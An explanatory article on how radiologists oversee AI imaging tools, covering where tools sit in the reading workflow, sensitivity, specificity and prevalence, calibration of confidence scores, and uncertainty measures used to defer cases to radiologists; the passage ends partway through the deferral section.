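# Radiologist oversight of AI diagnostic imaging: confidence scores, known failures and when to stop

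## How AI tools read medical images and what the radiologist supervises

A radiologist is a doctor who diagnoses disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans and mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and writes a report for the clinician who requested them. Over the past decade, companies have released many hundreds of software products that apply artificial intelligence (AI) to these images. Radiologist oversight means that a radiologist checks the software's output, corrects it where necessary and takes responsibility for the report. How much the radiologist can check depends on where the software is used in the process between scan and report, and on when its output appears.

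Most tools that look for disease are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. The developer feeds in images with known labels (cancer or no cancer, for example) and adjusts the settings until the program's output matches the labels as closely as possible. For a new image, the trained network returns a score, often with an outline around the suspicious region. If the score is above a set threshold, the tool reports the finding as present. The score can be read as a probability only if someone has shown that it matches how often the finding is actually present.

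### From scanner to signed report

When a patient has a chest X-ray for a persistent cough, a radiographer takes the image and checks its quality. The image goes to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), and the examination joins a worklist, the queue from which radiologists pick their next case. A radiologist opens it, compares it with earlier images, dictates the findings and a conclusion, and signs the report.

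*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (Kocak, 2026) describes how software can enter at almost all of these steps, from acquisition to final report. A triage tool analyses the image as soon as it reaches the archive and moves urgent cases, such as a collapsed lung, up the worklist. The radiologist still reads every case, so the harm a triage tool can do is mostly delay, because a case it wrongly passes over waits while flagged cases are read first. Kocak cites a simulation in which the average wait for critical findings fell but the longest wait could grow without specific safeguards.

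Once the radiologist opens the examination, a detection tool can mark a suspicious spot, and other software can take measurements or line up the current image with older ones. Some tools score the whole examination. This is common for mammograms, where the decision is whether to call the woman back for further tests. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and an arbitrator settles disagreements. Software can replace one of the two radiologists.

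The newest AI tools work on the report itself. Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can draft findings for the radiologist to edit. They are not yet ordinary products in the United States. *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*, a company announcement from Mosaic Clinical Technologies, describes the company's own models as investigational; radiologists use them under a research protocol and review, edit and sign each draft. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, issued a discussion paper in August 2026 asking for views on how to assess and monitor devices of this kind.

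Most current tools do a single job, such as flagging a possible bleed in the brain or a fracture. If one of these tools leaves an image unmarked, that means only that it did not report the one thing it looks for, and the radiologist still has to check for everything else. Some tools are broader. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes one that checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions.

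Hospitals also tend to accumulate AI tools. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) gives the example of a chest CT for which one tool writes to the PACS, another posts a risk score in its own worklist and a third needs a separate login. Each tool defines urgency differently, and the results reach the radiologist at different points in the reading. Curtis Langlotz, a past president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to separate the true detections from the false ones.

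### Measuring a tool on 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have lung cancer. A tool gives each image a score from 0 to 100. The table shows illustrative results at three score thresholds.

| Tool flags scores | Cancer, flagged | Cancer, not flagged | No cancer, flagged | No cancer, not flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 80 | 60 | 40 | 18 | 882 | 60% | 98% |
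| above 50 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 80% | 90% |
| above 20 | 95 | 5 | 270 | 630 | 95% | 70% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, which is 80 of 100, or 80%, at a threshold of 50. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the tool does not flag, which is 810 of 900, or 90%, at the same threshold. The positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged patient has the disease, and it depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common the disease is.

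All three rows show the same software at different thresholds, and each gain in sensitivity lowers specificity. A manufacturer's claim of 95% sensitivity therefore means little without the specificity at the same threshold.

To compare tools across all thresholds, researchers plot sensitivity against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, which is 100% minus the specificity. The resulting receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve runs from the corner where the tool flags nobody to the corner where it flags everybody. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, which is 0.5 for scores no better than a coin toss and 1 for perfect separation. Connecting the three points in the table and the two corners with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.92. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen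 patient without it, with ties counting as half.

The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks cases. It includes thresholds that no hospital would choose, and two tools with the same AUC can perform quite differently at the threshold in use. Halving every score would not change the AUC, so a high AUC is not evidence that a score of 80 means an 80% chance of cancer.

All of these figures depend on knowing which 100 patients have cancer. The evidence used to determine this is called the reference standard. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024), guidance from the specialty's UK professional body, gives biopsy-proven cancer and long follow-up with no adverse consequences as examples. Other studies rely on a panel of experts. Weak standards distort the table in predictable ways. If the original radiologist's report is treated as the truth, a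 cancer that both the radiologist and the tool missed is recorded as a correct negative, and a cancer that only the tool found is recorded as a false alarm.

The College asks that test patients without the disease resemble the people doctors refer, because some of those people will have conditions that mimic the disease. Testing on healthy volunteers would produce a higher specificity than hospitals would see in practice. The College also wants hospitals to measure radiologists' accuracy before the tool is introduced and again when they work with it, because patients receive the combined result when a tool is used for decision support.

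### When the radiologist sees the output

In concurrent reading, the marks or the score are on the screen from the start. A radiologist still reads the images of all 1,000 patients in the table, so at a threshold of 50 they can in principle dismiss the 90 false alarms and find the 20 unmarked cancers. But the marks influence the search, and the radiologist may follow a wrong suggestion where an unaided reading would have been right (automation bias). Because the radiologist never forms an independent opinion, nobody can establish afterwards what they would have concluded alone. A draft report influences the radiologist even more, because it presents a worded conclusion before they have formed their own.

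In second-reader use, the radiologist reads the image unaided and commits to an opinion before seeing the tool's output. The tool's misses do less damage because the radiologist has already searched the whole image without its marks, and its output may reveal something the radiologist overlooked. This takes more time, and a false alarm can still lead the radiologist to abandon a correct first opinion. Kocak describes a lighter version, in which software compares the text of the report with its own findings on the image and raises an alert only when they differ. Too many false alerts would undermine trust in the software.

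Breast screening has a similar safeguard, called the "additional reader". If two radiologists agree that a woman needs no further tests but the tool flags her mammogram, an arbitrator reviews it. Cancers that neither the radiologists nor the tool notices will still be missed, but the tool doesn't replace any human reading.

Oversight works differently when the tool's output determines which examinations a human reads. Suppose the hospital uses the tool in the table as a filter, and radiologists read only the flagged images. At a threshold of 50, they read 170 images and can clear the 90 false alarms, but they never see the other 830, which include 20 cancers. Lowering the threshold to 20 reduces the missed cancers to five, but radiologists must then read 365 images. Human review in this arrangement can correct false positives but not false negatives. The hospital may discover the missed cancers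 later if it audits a sample of the unread images or if a patient returns with symptoms.

Replacing one of two screening readers with an AI tool is a partial form of the same thing. In the "supporting reader" arrangement that Kocak describes, the tool counts as the second reader only when it agrees with the first radiologist. If they disagree, a second radiologist reads the case. If both miss a cancer, no second radiologist reads the case, as one would in ordinary double reading.

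The number of cancers that both the radiologist and the tool miss depends on whether they fail on the same images. If each misses 20 of the 100 cancers and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about four. If they fail on the same difficult images, the number approaches 20. Kocak argues for pairing radiologists with software because their errors overlap only in part, with human errors often coming from fatigue, distraction or a lapse of perception, and software errors from unfamiliar kinds of image or missing clinical context. That is plausible, but a hospital would need to know how much the errors of its own radiologists and tool overlap, which can't be calculated from their separate sensitivities.

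In the most autonomous use of these tools, no human reads the examination. Blake reports that the company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast screening examinations in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist. If that account is right, radiologists no longer oversee those women's individual cases, and the only remaining checks are on the system as a whole.

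### Authorised tools and their use

The most complete public count of AI medical devices is the US FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list, which the agency updated on 4 September 2026 (*CDRH New*, 2026). In *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 devices on the list, 1,230 of them in radiology, and found none that uses generative AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) gives the same total and dates the latest decision to 29 June 2026.

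The radiology figure may be incomplete. The FDA states that its list is not comprehensive, since it finds devices mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms. Not all 1,230 devices are meant to detect disease. *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* (Carey) reports that image-processing software was the largest group among the 211 devices the agency added in July 2025, with 58.

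Authorisation is also limited evidence that a device benefits patients. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 devices were authorised through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, generally without a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of the devices authorised up to early December 2025. Only three of the 1,357 had a study that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Such a search can miss studies that do not name the product, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion that few devices have been tested this way.

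Figures on actual use are less certain. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) notes that authorisation records do not measure clinical adoption. Rad AI, which sells reporting software, projects that its products will reach 20% of the US radiology market, or more than 80 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). This forecast covers software that helps to produce reports, so it does not show how often radiologists read images with a detection tool's marks on the screen.

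### Who answers for what

The manufacturer is responsible for the device. In the United Kingdom, guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists assigns post-market surveillance, the tracking of a product's safety after sale, to industry. A national safety standard requires suppliers in England to verify that their products are safe, and manufacturers must document the intended purpose, limitations and possible risks. The College also warns in its guidance that regulatory approval does not necessarily mean a product will be clinically effective in a particular hospital.

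The hospital is responsible for how the tool is used locally. The College expects it to check that the tool's intended purpose fits the problem at hand, confirm the claimed accuracy, and plan for the effects of false negatives and false positives. The hospital should also monitor the tool on its own systems and have a clear procedure, with a named contact, for reporting unexpected errors to the vendor.

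The radiologist is responsible for the report. Kocak treats the radiologist's final responsibility for AI-assisted decisions as a design principle, which means the radiologist must be able to override the tool. This principle works for concurrent and second-reader use. It is hard to see how a radiologist could be responsible for a mammogram that was reported as normal without anyone looking at it. Responsibility then has to fall on the manufacturer and the screening programme.

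In April 2026 the trade news site AuntMinnie reported that the FDA had rejected arguments from some in the industry for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review, including a broad claim that users can detect performance problems. The agency's log lists a further notice on exempting detection, diagnosis and triage software on 16 September, so the April decision may not be final. The table suggests why the claim about users is doubtful. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, it would miss ten more cancers in every 1,000 such patients, spread over several radiologists and perhaps several weeks. Each radiologist might see one or two of these extra misses, and a tool with 80% sensitivity misses that many anyway.

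## What an AI confidence score means

A radiologist usually sees the tool's score on each case. If a mammogram in a screening programme scores 87, the true chance of cancer could be only a few per cent, though the score is easily misread as an 87% chance. A score of 87 from a different product could mean something else.

### From raw output to the number on the screen

The final layer of a neural network produces a raw number, known as a logit, for each finding. It can take any positive or negative value, and higher values mean stronger evidence for the finding. A function called the sigmoid converts the logit z into a number between 0 and 1:

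p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 to 0.50, a logit of 1.9 to 0.87 and a logit of −1.9 to 0.13. If findings can occur together, such as a fracture and fluid in the chest, the tool applies the sigmoid to each one separately. If the categories exclude one another, such as normal, benign and malignant, developers use the softmax function, which divides e^z for each category, where z is its logit, by the sum of e^z over all categories. Logits of 1, 0 and 2 become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, which add up to 1. When the values are nearly equal (high entropy), some systems leave the case to a human reader, a rule called deferral.

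Both functions return numbers that look like probabilities, but nothing in the formulas makes them match real frequencies. Training pushes the outputs towards the labels, so they may come close on images that resemble the training images. But a large network can keep reducing its training error by moving its outputs nearer to 0 and 1 even after it classifies the training images correctly, which makes it overconfident on new ones. The outputs may also fail to match real frequencies in a clinic that sees far less disease than the training collection contained.

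The product then converts the network's output for display. The developer may multiply it by 100, merge the scores of several suspicious spots into one, or sort the results into bands. Companies often keep the method secret, and *Is a score enough?* (Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scales differ widely even for the same disease. MammoScreen, a mammography product, rates examinations from 1 (lowest suspicion) to 10, while a product from iCAD gives percentages. A third, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, scores each suspicious area from 0 to 100. According to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, its developer recommends calling the woman back at a score of 10 or more. Scores of 11 and 87 therefore lead to the same recommendation, and a user who dismissed 11 as low would misread the scale.

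A score of 87 can mean different things on different products. One might show the sigmoid output multiplied by 100, while another might show a rank, so that 87 means the mammogram scored higher than 87% of screening mammograms. With the rank, 13% of women score 87 or more. If 0.6% of all the women screened have cancer, fewer than 5% of those scoring 87 or more can have it, even if they include every cancer case.

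Categories and colours involve the same kind of choice. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study of software that sorts mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk. Among women who had standard digital mammograms, the software would recall 14% if only "elevated" counted as positive, and 41.8% if "intermediate" counted too. The radiologists recalled 7.2%. Bernstein and colleagues also point out a problem with red and green displays, which is that about 8% of men of European descent have red-green colour blindness.

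A single product's scores can also change with the equipment. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, researchers applied the same cut-off score of 23 to mammograms from several manufacturers' machines. The tool flagged 23.5% of the examinations from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines. A shortage of cancers in the Philips group is unlikely to explain the difference, since radiologists working without AI had found 5.73 cancers per 1,000 women there. Of the 16 cancers that radiologists found at screening but the tool would not have flagged, 12 were on Philips images.

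### Calibration

A tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens to patients. Of all the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of pneumonia, 30% should turn out to have pneumonia. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, write the condition as

E[Y | S] = S

where S is the score on a scale from 0 to 1, Y is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for a patient without it, and E[Y | S] is the share of patients with that score who have the disease.

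Few patients have the same score, so analysts usually group the scores into bands. A reliability diagram has one point for each band, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the observed share of patients with the disease on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated tool lie on the diagonal. A tool overstates the risk in bands whose points fall below the diagonal and understates it in bands whose points fall above.

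The table below does this for the 1,000 chest X-ray patients in the earlier example, 100 of whom had lung cancer. The average scores are assumed for illustration.

| Score | Patients | Average score | Patients with cancer | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 80 | 78 | 90 | 60 | 77% |
| above 50, up to 80 | 92 | 65 | 20 | 22% |
| above 20, up to 50 | 195 | 35 | 15 | 8% |
| 20 or below | 635 | 10 | 5 | 0.8% |

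The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between the score and the observed share, with each band weighted by its number of patients:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |r_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of patients in band b, N is the total number of patients, r_b is the observed share with the disease and s_b is the average score, written as a fraction. For the table, this gives 0.078 × 0.13 + 0.092 × 0.43 + 0.195 × 0.27 + 0.635 × 0.09, or about 0.16. The scores are too high by 16 percentage points on average. They add up to about 262 predicted cancers in a group that has 100.

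None of this affects the tool's AUC of about 0.92, which depends only on the order of the scores. A hospital could use the scores to decide whom to examine first, but not to tell a patient with a score of 65 that they have a 65% chance of cancer.

A low ECE isn't enough either. A tool that gave all 1,000 patients a score of 10% would have an ECE of zero but would be useless, because it wouldn't separate patients with the disease from those without it. The ECE also depends on how the analyst divides the scores into bands; Wang and colleagues note that the curve changes with band size. When a disease is rare, nearly everyone falls into the lowest band, so the ECE can be low even if the few high scores, which radiologists act on, are badly wrong. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) mention another measure, the Brier score, in *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European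 Society of Medical Imaging Informatics. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and both poor separation and poor calibration make it worse. Klontzas and colleagues add that measures of calibration and uncertainty still have little real-world use in imaging.

### Correcting the probabilities

If a tool ranks patients well but its probabilities are off, an analyst can correct them without retraining the network. This requires a set of cases with known outcomes. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to them, which for a logit z gives

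p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·z + b)))

The analyst chooses the a and b that minimize the log-loss, a penalty that is heaviest when the tool was confident and wrong. The value of a stretches or compresses the logits, and b shifts them all up or down.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single adjustable value, the temperature T, before the sigmoid or softmax. With T = 2, a logit of 1.9 gives 0.72 instead of 0.87. A temperature above 1 suits a tool whose scores are too extreme in both directions. Temperature scaling can't correct scores that are too high throughout, because a score above 50% stays above 50% at any temperature. In the table, 22% of the patients with an average score of 65 had cancer, and only a shift like b can lower that score to 22.

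As long as a and T are positive, neither correction changes how the scores rank patients in a two-way decision such as cancer or no cancer, so the AUC stays the same. The correction holds for patients and images like those used to fit it, and a scanner update may require a new one.

### How rare disease changes the meaning of a flag

A hospital might use the same tool on patients with worrying symptoms and on people without symptoms who attend screening. Suppose the tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% in both groups. The table shows the results it would give for 10,000 patients at three levels of prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

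| Prevalence | Disease, flagged | No disease, flagged | Disease, not flagged | No disease, not flagged | PPV | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 4,500 | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 100 | 8,100 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 0.6% | 54 | 994 | 6 | 8,946 | 5% | 0.07% |

At 10% prevalence, half of the flagged patients have the disease. At 0.6%, which is close to the rate of cancer in breast screening, about one in 20 does, because the 10% of healthy people whom the tool wrongly flags far outnumber the patients with cancer. The false omission rate, the share of unflagged patients who have the disease, falls from 10% to 0.07%. This figure means little unless the reader knows how common the disease is, since a tool that never flagged anyone would have a false omission rate of only 0.6% in the same population.

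The top row matters because the studies that manufacturers submit to regulators commonly have a prevalence of about 50%, mainly to keep the number of patients manageable, as Klontzas and colleagues point out. A PPV from such a study is of little use to a screening programme.

What a calibrated score means depends on prevalence. Suppose a tool's score of 0.80 is an accurate probability in a group where half the patients are diseased. The odds of disease in that group are 1 to 1 before the scan. A probability of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence in the image has multiplied the odds by four. In a population with a prevalence of 0.6%, the odds before the scan are about 1 to 166. The same evidence raises them to about 1 to 41, a probability of 2.4%. A tool that still displays 0.80 overstates the risk by a factor of more than 30.

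The correction subtracts about 5.1 from every logit, which is the kind of shift b makes in Platt scaling. It assumes that images of diseased patients look the same in both populations, and that images of healthy patients do too. This is doubtful for screening, where cancers tend to be smaller and at an earlier stage, so a hospital would still need to check the corrected probabilities on its own patients.

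Measured results are close to the figures in the table. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* evaluates a tool for detecting brain bleeds on 435 head scans from the surgical department of one university hospital. About one patient in ten had a bleed. The tool's sensitivity and specificity were both at least 90%, but its PPV was 56.7%.

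Published judgements differ on whether so many false alarms are acceptable, but they are compatible because the harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. Klontzas and colleagues discuss an authorised tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, on scans ordered for other reasons. With a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of 95% and a prevalence of 3%, 63% of its flags are false. They conclude that a hospital with those figures would have seen that it should not deploy the tool. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, which pools studies of brain-bleed tools, estimates that 40–50% of alerts are false in unselected emergency patients and calls this manageable. An alert for a brain bleed brings a radiologist to the scan sooner, whereas a false embolism alert can lead to further scans and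 unnecessary treatment with drugs that prevent clotting.

### A stroke tool that performed as advertised

*Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that stopped using an AI tool because of its false alarms. The tool looked for large vessel occlusion, a blockage of a major artery that causes a severe stroke, on CT scans of the blood vessels. Between 1 and 27 September 2021, 48 emergency patients had the scan and two of them had an occlusion. The tool found both, and its specificity was 92%. But its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its flags that were correct, was only a third, whereas the manufacturer had reported 95–98%. Radiologists came to see the tool as inaccurate.

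Prevalence accounts for nearly all the gap. It was 4.1% at the hospital and between 45.0% and 62.2% in the manufacturer's figures. With the sensitivity and specificity the hospital measured, the PPV at the manufacturer's prevalences would have been about 91–95%.

Scaringi and colleagues call this the accuracy paradox and say a cognitive bias probably explains the radiologists' verdict. That seems only partly right. Anyone who thought the tool fell short of its advertised sensitivity or specificity was mistaken, but most of its alerts were in fact false. Depending on how much time the true alerts saved, the false ones could be a good reason to remove the tool.

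The sample is also very small. A tool that finds two out of two occlusions could have a true sensitivity as low as 16%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, which covers 11 studies and 10,937 patients, reports a pooled sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. At a prevalence of 4.1%, a tool with those figures would have a PPV of about 43%, so more than half of its flags would still be false.

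### Printing error rates beside the score

Bernstein and colleagues propose showing two error rates with each score. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged patients who do not have the disease, or 100% minus the PPV. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged patients who do have it. Both are calculated as if the hospital used that score as its threshold for flagging patients. In their example, a breast cancer tool gives a score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a false discovery rate of 98% and a false omission rate of 0.24%. This means that 2% of women who score 0.2 or more have cancer, compared with about one in 400 of those who score less.

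*A universal translator for AI scores* (Chung, Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) reports false discovery and false omission rates for an open-source tool on 130,712 screening mammograms, 907 of them positive. Between a threshold at the low end of the scale and one at the high end, the false discovery rate fell from 99.27% to 60.98%, while the false omission rate rose from 0.03% to 0.65%. Even at the high end, about three in five flagged mammograms were false alarms. The false omission rate there is close to the share of positives in the whole set (0.69%) because such a high threshold leaves most cancers unflagged.

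The false omission rate is particularly relevant when a tool decides which examinations a human reads. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* plots this rate against the share of mammograms the tool removes from radiologists' workload, so a programme can see how the risk grows as the tool removes more.

To estimate these rates, Bernstein and colleagues recommend running the tool on the hospital's own past cases. They warn that rates calculated from the company's sensitivity and specificity may be wrong for the hospital, even after adjusting for prevalence, because its patients may differ in other ways. Testing the tool locally takes a great many cases if the disease is rare. A hospital that tested the tool in the prevalence table on 10,000 past mammograms would base its false omission rate on six missed cancers, and it would need follow-up to find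 them. The hospital would have to repeat the test after any software update that changes the scores.

These rates describe everyone above or below a given score, so a radiologist could misread them by applying them to a single patient. In the lung cancer example, 90 of the 170 patients with scores above 50 had no cancer, a false discovery rate of 53%. A radiologist who saw that rate beside a score of 55 might conclude that the patient had a 47% chance of cancer, but only 22% of patients with scores between 50 and 80 had it. A locally calibrated probability would estimate the individual patient's chance of cancer more directly and would require the same kind of data.

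A single hospital-wide rate also averages over patients with different risks. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* examined 194 mammograms with lesions that radiologists had already classed as suspicious. The score that best separated malignant from benign lesions was 19 when the radiologists' suspicion was low and 63 when it was higher.

Bernstein and colleagues hypothesize that radiologists who see the error rates will agree with one another more often and raise fewer false alarms. To test this, they suggest that radiologists read the same images twice, about 30 days apart, once with the score alone and once with the rates added.

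### What radiologists mean by "likely"

Radiologists express their own confidence in words, and those words affect treatment. MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* gives the example of a chest X-ray report. If the report calls pneumonia "possible", the doctor may order a CT scan to confirm it, but if it calls pneumonia "likely", the doctor may prescribe antibiotics straight away.

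Wang and colleagues tested whether such phrases match how often disease is present. They collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, dated January to September 2023, and treated the more detailed CT report as the truth. They used a survey in which radiologists had said what each phrase meant to them, and converted each phrase into a range of probabilities because people who say "likely" rarely have an exact figure in mind. "Consistent with" fell mostly between 90% and 100%, and "may represent" spread widely around 50%.

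The radiologists tended to be overconfident when they used strong phrases such as "likely" and underconfident when they used weak ones such as "possibly". They understated the probability of atelectasis, a common partial collapse of the lung, and overstated that of infection, which is harder to identify on an X-ray. The radiologists also differed from one another. Wang and colleagues calculated which wording changes would bring the phrases closer to the observed frequencies. For edema, or excess fluid in the lungs, they advised replacing "present" and "likely" with "may".

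These results have several weaknesses. Patients who have both an X-ray and a CT scan are probably not typical of everyone who has an X-ray, and a CT report is itself a radiologist's opinion. A language model extracted the findings from the reports and was slightly less accurate on the CT reports. It is also uncertain what probability each phrase represents. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) notes that experts rate the same phrase inconsistently and that context changes its meaning, so "probably pneumonia" conveys a different certainty from "probably pneumonia given patient history". Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from radiologists using "likely" to mean a lower probability than the survey assigned to it. A doctor reading the report would face the same ambiguity.

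Wang and colleagues showed that the substitutions improved calibration on a second set of reports when a computer applied them. They left open whether radiologists would accept such advice and could change their wording in practice.

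## Uncertainty measures and handing cases back to the radiologist

An AI tool can give two mammograms the same score of 30, even though one score is more trustworthy than the other. One mammogram may closely resemble thousands of images in the tool's training collection, while the other comes from a machine whose images the developer never used. The score describes how strongly the image suggests cancer. An uncertainty measure is a second number that estimates how likely the tool is to be wrong about that image. A hospital could use it for deferral, leaving cases with high uncertainty to a radiologist.

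Calibration does not supply this second number. A calibrated score of 30% is right on average for the women who receive it, but it does not show which of them have ambiguous images and which have images the network handles badly.

### What each method computes

The simplest measure is the entropy of the output. For a probability p of disease, it is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. An output of 0.02 has an entropy of 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.14. An output of 0.44 gives 0.44 × 1.18 + 0.56 × 0.84, or about 0.99.

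The entropy of a single output adds no information to that output. Deferring every case with an entropy above 0.57 is the same as deferring every output between about 0.13 and 0.87. Entropy also peaks at an output of 0.5, which may not be where the decisions are closest. If a screening programme recalls women at outputs of 0.10 or more, the closest decisions are those near 0.10, where the entropy is only 0.47.

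A second method compares the outputs of several networks, together called an ensemble. The developer trains them for the same task from different random starting values, or on different samples of the data, and runs each new image through all of them. The table shows invented outputs from five networks for three mammograms.

| Outputs of five networks | Average | Entropy of the average | Standard deviation |
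|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.02, 0.05, 0.33, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 |

The entropy of the average is the same for the first two mammograms, so only the standard deviation shows that the networks disagree about the second. Agreement on 0.44 suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. Wide disagreement suggests that the training data were not enough to determine how to read such an image, and more data might help. Neither measure would send the third mammogram back to the radiologist, even if the woman has cancer.

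Training five networks takes a lot of computation, but running one network repeatedly with dropout can imitate an ensemble. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units. Developers often use it during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one unit. If dropout stays on in use, the same image gives a slightly different output on each run, and the spread of those outputs measures the uncertainty. In *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*, Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2024) tested a variant, which drops whole layers, on 6,477 suspicious regions from Dutch mammograms, 14.1% of them malignant. With specificity matched to that of two radiologists, the network's sensitivity was 92.1% for all regions. For the half with the lowest uncertainty, sensitivity was similar whether they measured uncertainty by the variance of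 the outputs (96.9%) or the entropy of their average (97.1%).

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses for each image. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%, and collects n cases with known diagnoses that were not used in training. Each case gets a misfit score, for instance 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. The developer sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 cases and an α of 10%, this is the 90th score. If the cut-off is 0.70, the set for a new image contains every diagnosis to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.30. If the network gives cancer a probability of 0.87, the set contains only "cancer". If the probability is 0.55, the set contains both "cancer" and "no cancer", and the system could defer the case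 to the radiologist.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here X is the new image, Y is its true diagnosis and C(X) is the set. The guarantee holds however poor the network is, as long as the new case and the n earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging population satisfy this. But the probability is an average over new patients and over the collections of n cases that the developer might have drawn, so it does not guarantee a 90% chance that a particular patient's set contains the true diagnosis.

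A 90% guarantee is an average over all images, so the error rate can be higher among the cases the tool doesn't hand back to the radiologist. Sets that contain both diagnoses are always correct, so if half of all images get such a set, every error falls in the other half, where the error rate could be 20%. Rare disease is a more serious problem. In breast screening, a system that always returned "no cancer" would easily meet a 90% guarantee because so few women screened have cancer. The developer can set a separate cut-off using only cancer cases, which makes the guarantee apply to women with cancer as a group, but this requires enough cancer cases.

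Out-of-distribution detection measures how much an image differs from the training images, regardless of the diagnosis. A common approach compares the network's internal values for the new image with those for the training images, and hands the case to the radiologist if they differ too much. Simpler checks can run before the network does. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for managing the safety of radiology AI, recommends confirming the type of scan, the body part and the scanner settings, and measuring noise and motion. A failed check is a reason to distrust the score, though the score may still be right. An ordinary image from a familiar machine would pass even if the network had missed a faint cancer on it.

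It is unclear how many products have any of these features. Cardoso and colleagues wrote in 2023 that checks on a tool's output, including uncertainty estimates, were "only seldom in place". They suggested that hospitals add these checks to the platform that runs their AI tools.

### Choosing the cases to hand back

Handing a case to a radiologist helps only if the radiologist is more likely than the tool to get it right. Early systems focused on how likely the tool was to be right. *MAMMO* (2018) describes software that diagnoses a mammogram and also predicts whether its diagnosis can be relied on without a radiologist. The software tended to keep the cases of lower-risk women, such as younger women and those with less dense breasts or no family history of breast cancer. A screening programme had already recalled most of the women in the test, so the results are weak evidence of how the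 software would perform in ordinary screening.

Later systems learned the rule from data. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an uncertainty estimate to an existing deferral method. On chest X-rays with possible pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), both versions had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, of 0.96. The version with the uncertainty estimate deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the version without it.

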